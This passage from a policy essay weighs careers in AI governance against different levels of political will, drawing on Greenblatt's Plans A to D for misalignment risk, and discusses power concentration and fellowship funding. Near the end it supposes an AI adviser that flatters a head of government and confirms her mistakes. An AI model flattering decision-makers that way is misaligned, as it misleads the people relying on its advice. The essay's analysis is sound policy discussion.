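Wildeford has also seen many people go from knowing very little about policy to being a leading expert on a narrow subject within a year. He recommends studying what the fastest of them did each week. But a study of people who rose quickly leaves out those who did the same things and failed. If a thousand people move to Washington and meet everyone they can, and ten succeed, all ten may recommend it even though it failed for 99% of those who tried. Wildeford does warn his readers that their strengths differ from those of the people they are studying.

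People may also need credentials to get a role in a decision. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression, which he believed the central bank had made worse by letting banks fail. President Bush would almost certainly not have appointed someone who had only read about banking for a year. A quick learner may be able to get a junior post near a decision, but posts with formal authority usually go to people with a long record.

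### Which work suits how much political will?

How useful a post is also depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do about the risks. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of this political will. The table gives the conditions for the four plans in the title, and the last column lists the people who would matter most, as inferred from those conditions.

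| Plan | Support | Time it provides | People who would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled progress | Negotiators, inspectors and legislators |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Security officials and government scientists |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Executives and safety researchers |
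| D | Hardly any support from institutions | Little or none | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |

In Plan C, the company tries to hand safety work over to AI systems quickly, even if the result is somewhat unreliable. An outsider who applied for a government job that required a security clearance at the start of a nine-month lead would probably begin work after the lead had ended, while a researcher already at the company could start the same day. Under Plan A, a law student who wanted to specialise in arms control could finish her degree and still have most of the decade left.

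In late 2026 the United States seems to be somewhere between Plans C and D, though individual companies differ. Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks is shorter than the two months at the low end of Plan C's range. The federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. If this continues, people inside the companies have the best chance of influencing the outcome.

However, political will can change faster than people can retrain. In 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* published Plan A, a detailed proposal for delaying superintelligence. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as the group's positive vision. Lawfare reports that by early August Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. Wildeford wrote the same month that officials were considering ideas they would have laughed at four months earlier. If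 that is right, people who train only for the current level of political support may be ready for the wrong plan.

This gives some value to people who can work under several plans. Someone who knows how to check what a data centre is running could help inspectors under Plan A, a government agency under Plan B or a company's security team under Plan C. A specialist in one company's internal procedures has fewer options. People can also try to raise political will by briefing legislators or explaining the risks to the public. The p, q and d model leaves out these efforts because it treats each role's authority as fixed.

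Moving from one role to another has drawbacks. Some safety researchers have urged colleagues at AI companies to go into government, where officials are less sure what to do and a knowledgeable person might have more influence. Others fear that the companies would lose the people most concerned about safety. Government hiring is also slow, so an employee who resigns before she has a start date could spend the critical months working in neither place.

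### Would prepared people make a difference?

Prepared people may be outnumbered. *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) is by one of the four members of the Canadian government's 30-person AI strategy task force who focused on safety. The others had come to talk about growth. Four people can still raise questions that nobody else would, but the government can ignore them and say it consulted safety experts. A post with the power to block something, or at least to see the test results, would be worth much more than a seat on a large advisory panel.

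Prepared people may also adopt their employers' views. People often worry about this at AI companies, but an official who fears losing access to the president has a similar reason to soften a warning. So d may not stay at 0.02 over a ten-year career, and it could become negative if the person's reputation persuades others to trust a bad decision.

AI advice could make some preparation obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two each frontier company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. One more human researcher would then add very little labour, but a person who decides what the AI workers do, or whether to believe their results, could still matter a great deal.

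MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to leave some problems to later, better AI systems. But people may face decisions about power before AI can help them reliably, and they have to choose which systems to consult. An AI adviser that flatters a head of government could confirm her mistakes more persuasively than any human adviser. Preparation is therefore most likely to remain useful if it teaches people to question AI advice. Forethought suggests training managers to use the latest AI and asking decision-makers for soft commitments to use AI strategy advice. These steps would help only if the advice were good, and somebody would have to check that it was.

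A deeper objection is that institutions and rules matter more than the people in them. The cases from 1945 to 2020 support this, since the officials who acted fastest mostly relied on an earlier order or law. Bernanke, for all his expertise, could not have rescued AIG without the Federal Reserve's standing power to lend. He also failed to foresee the crisis despite that expertise, telling Congress in March 2007 that the problems in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

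But Bernanke and his colleagues still had to decide that the power applied to AIG, so rules and people partly complement each other. A standing power raises p for the role that holds it, and a well-prepared holder raises d. How much each matters depends on how much the rule leaves to judgement. If a law requires every company to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, most of the judgement goes into writing and checking the rule. But if a law instead lets an official stop a training run that poses an "unacceptable" risk, far more depends on who the official is.

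Preparing people can itself concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want key decision-makers to be cooperative, humble and competent, and to act for everyone's benefit. They suggest that voters, investors, consumers and journalists help responsible leaders and hinder the others. Few would object to that in general, but every faction believes its own members are the responsible ones, so a leader who fills the government with loyalists could describe that policy in the same words.

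This problem has already come up in AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that a small network with unusual views about AI would shape the law, perhaps to those companies' advantage. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what to think. The fellows provided knowledge that Congress lacked, but a legislator could reasonably want to know who was paying them.

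Programmes can reduce this danger by disclosing their funding and by teaching people of all parties, including officials who disagree with the organisers. Teaching an incumbent is also safer than replacing her, because voters, or whoever else has the right to choose, still decide who holds the office. None of this helps much if the course is slanted, and people who take the same course may all make the same mistake.

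Rules on appointments would be a stronger protection, and rivals might agree to them while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about the United States and China, each of which might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it. Similarly, neither American party knows who will be president in 2029, so both have some reason now to limit how many security and AI posts a president can fill with loyalists. After the 2028 election, the winning party will have much less reason to agree.
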